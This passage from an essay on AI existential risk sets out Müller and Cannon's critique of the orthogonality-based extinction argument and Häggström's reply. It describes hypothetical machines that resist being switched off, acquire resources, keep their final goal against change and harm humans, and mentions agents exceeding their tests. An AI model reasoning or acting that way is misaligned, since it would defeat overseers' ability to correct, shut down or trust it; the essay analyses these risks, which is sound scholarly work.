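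Some dangers don't require G to amplify itself. Ord notes that if AI made progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress and many of the same dangers. If people had to do the adapting, they would have a tenth of the time to do it.

### Müller and Cannon's charge

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for a risk of human extinction changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. They reconstruct it as follows:

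1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The first premise includes the expectation of an intelligence explosion. The second is the orthogonality thesis. In Bostrom's more cautious version, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake). Müller and Cannon think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but only if the first concerns general intelligence and the second concerns instrumental intelligence. General intelligence here is like human intelligence but greater, while instrumental intelligence is skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal. The conclusion then doesn't follow from the premises.

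If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals, decide that some are bad and give them up, so a machine with far greater general intelligence should be able to do this too.

If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the machine would be out of control. AlphaGo is superhuman at choosing moves, but it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside this frame and take into account, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who also decides which battles are worth fighting. If a machine can widen its frame far enough to consider robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, they see no reason why it should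 stop before considering whether winning at Go is worth the harm.

They conclude that no sound argument of this form exists yet, though they acknowledge they may have missed something. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, so their objection doesn't affect the narrower arguments about particular dangerous abilities.

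### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but doubts that it would often change it. Suppose that a machine wants to make as many paperclips as possible and considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by its current standard, the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it would usually keep the goal it has. It would change its goal in some cases, for example if a more powerful machine offered to build a mountain of paperclips in return and threatened to destroy every paperclip otherwise.

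Müller and Cannon also list thoughts that they say an imaginary, vastly improved AlphaGo could not have, such as the thought that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Similarly, if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", an intelligent machine will see that keeping a promise is not better than breaking it, all else being equal.

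This assumes that the machine isn't bound by any standard of "better" independent of its own goals. Häggström acknowledges that his reply would largely fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He is sceptical of this combination but doesn't claim to have refuted it. He also grants that his defence is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what is in dispute. However, even a machine that obeyed an objective morality might still kill us. If that morality required only maximising pleasure, the machine would have a strong reason to replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

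Häggström seems right that the two premises are compatible. The generality thesis concerns a machine's abilities, and the orthogonality thesis concerns what the machine uses them for. G could raise every ability, including moral reasoning, without determining the machine's goals. Häggström doesn't need a single measure for this, since he counts an agent as more intelligent if it improves in at least one respect and gets worse in none. Müller and Cannon would need the further claim that better moral reasoning reliably changes what a machine does. There is little evidence for this in present systems, and the finding that larger language models have more accurate beliefs without being more honest is slight evidence against it.

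Their question about frames is harder to answer. Häggström explains why a machine that understands the world would have reasons to protect itself and acquire resources whatever its goal, but he assumes that understanding when he assumes superintelligence. If G consisted only of skill at Go, it could rise forever without the machine learning that it has an off switch. Defenders of the risk argument therefore have to show that whatever amplifies itself also brings knowledge of the world, or that developers will supply that knowledge separately. Developers already supply much of it by training language models on human writing, and OpenAI's agents went far outside the tests they had been given.
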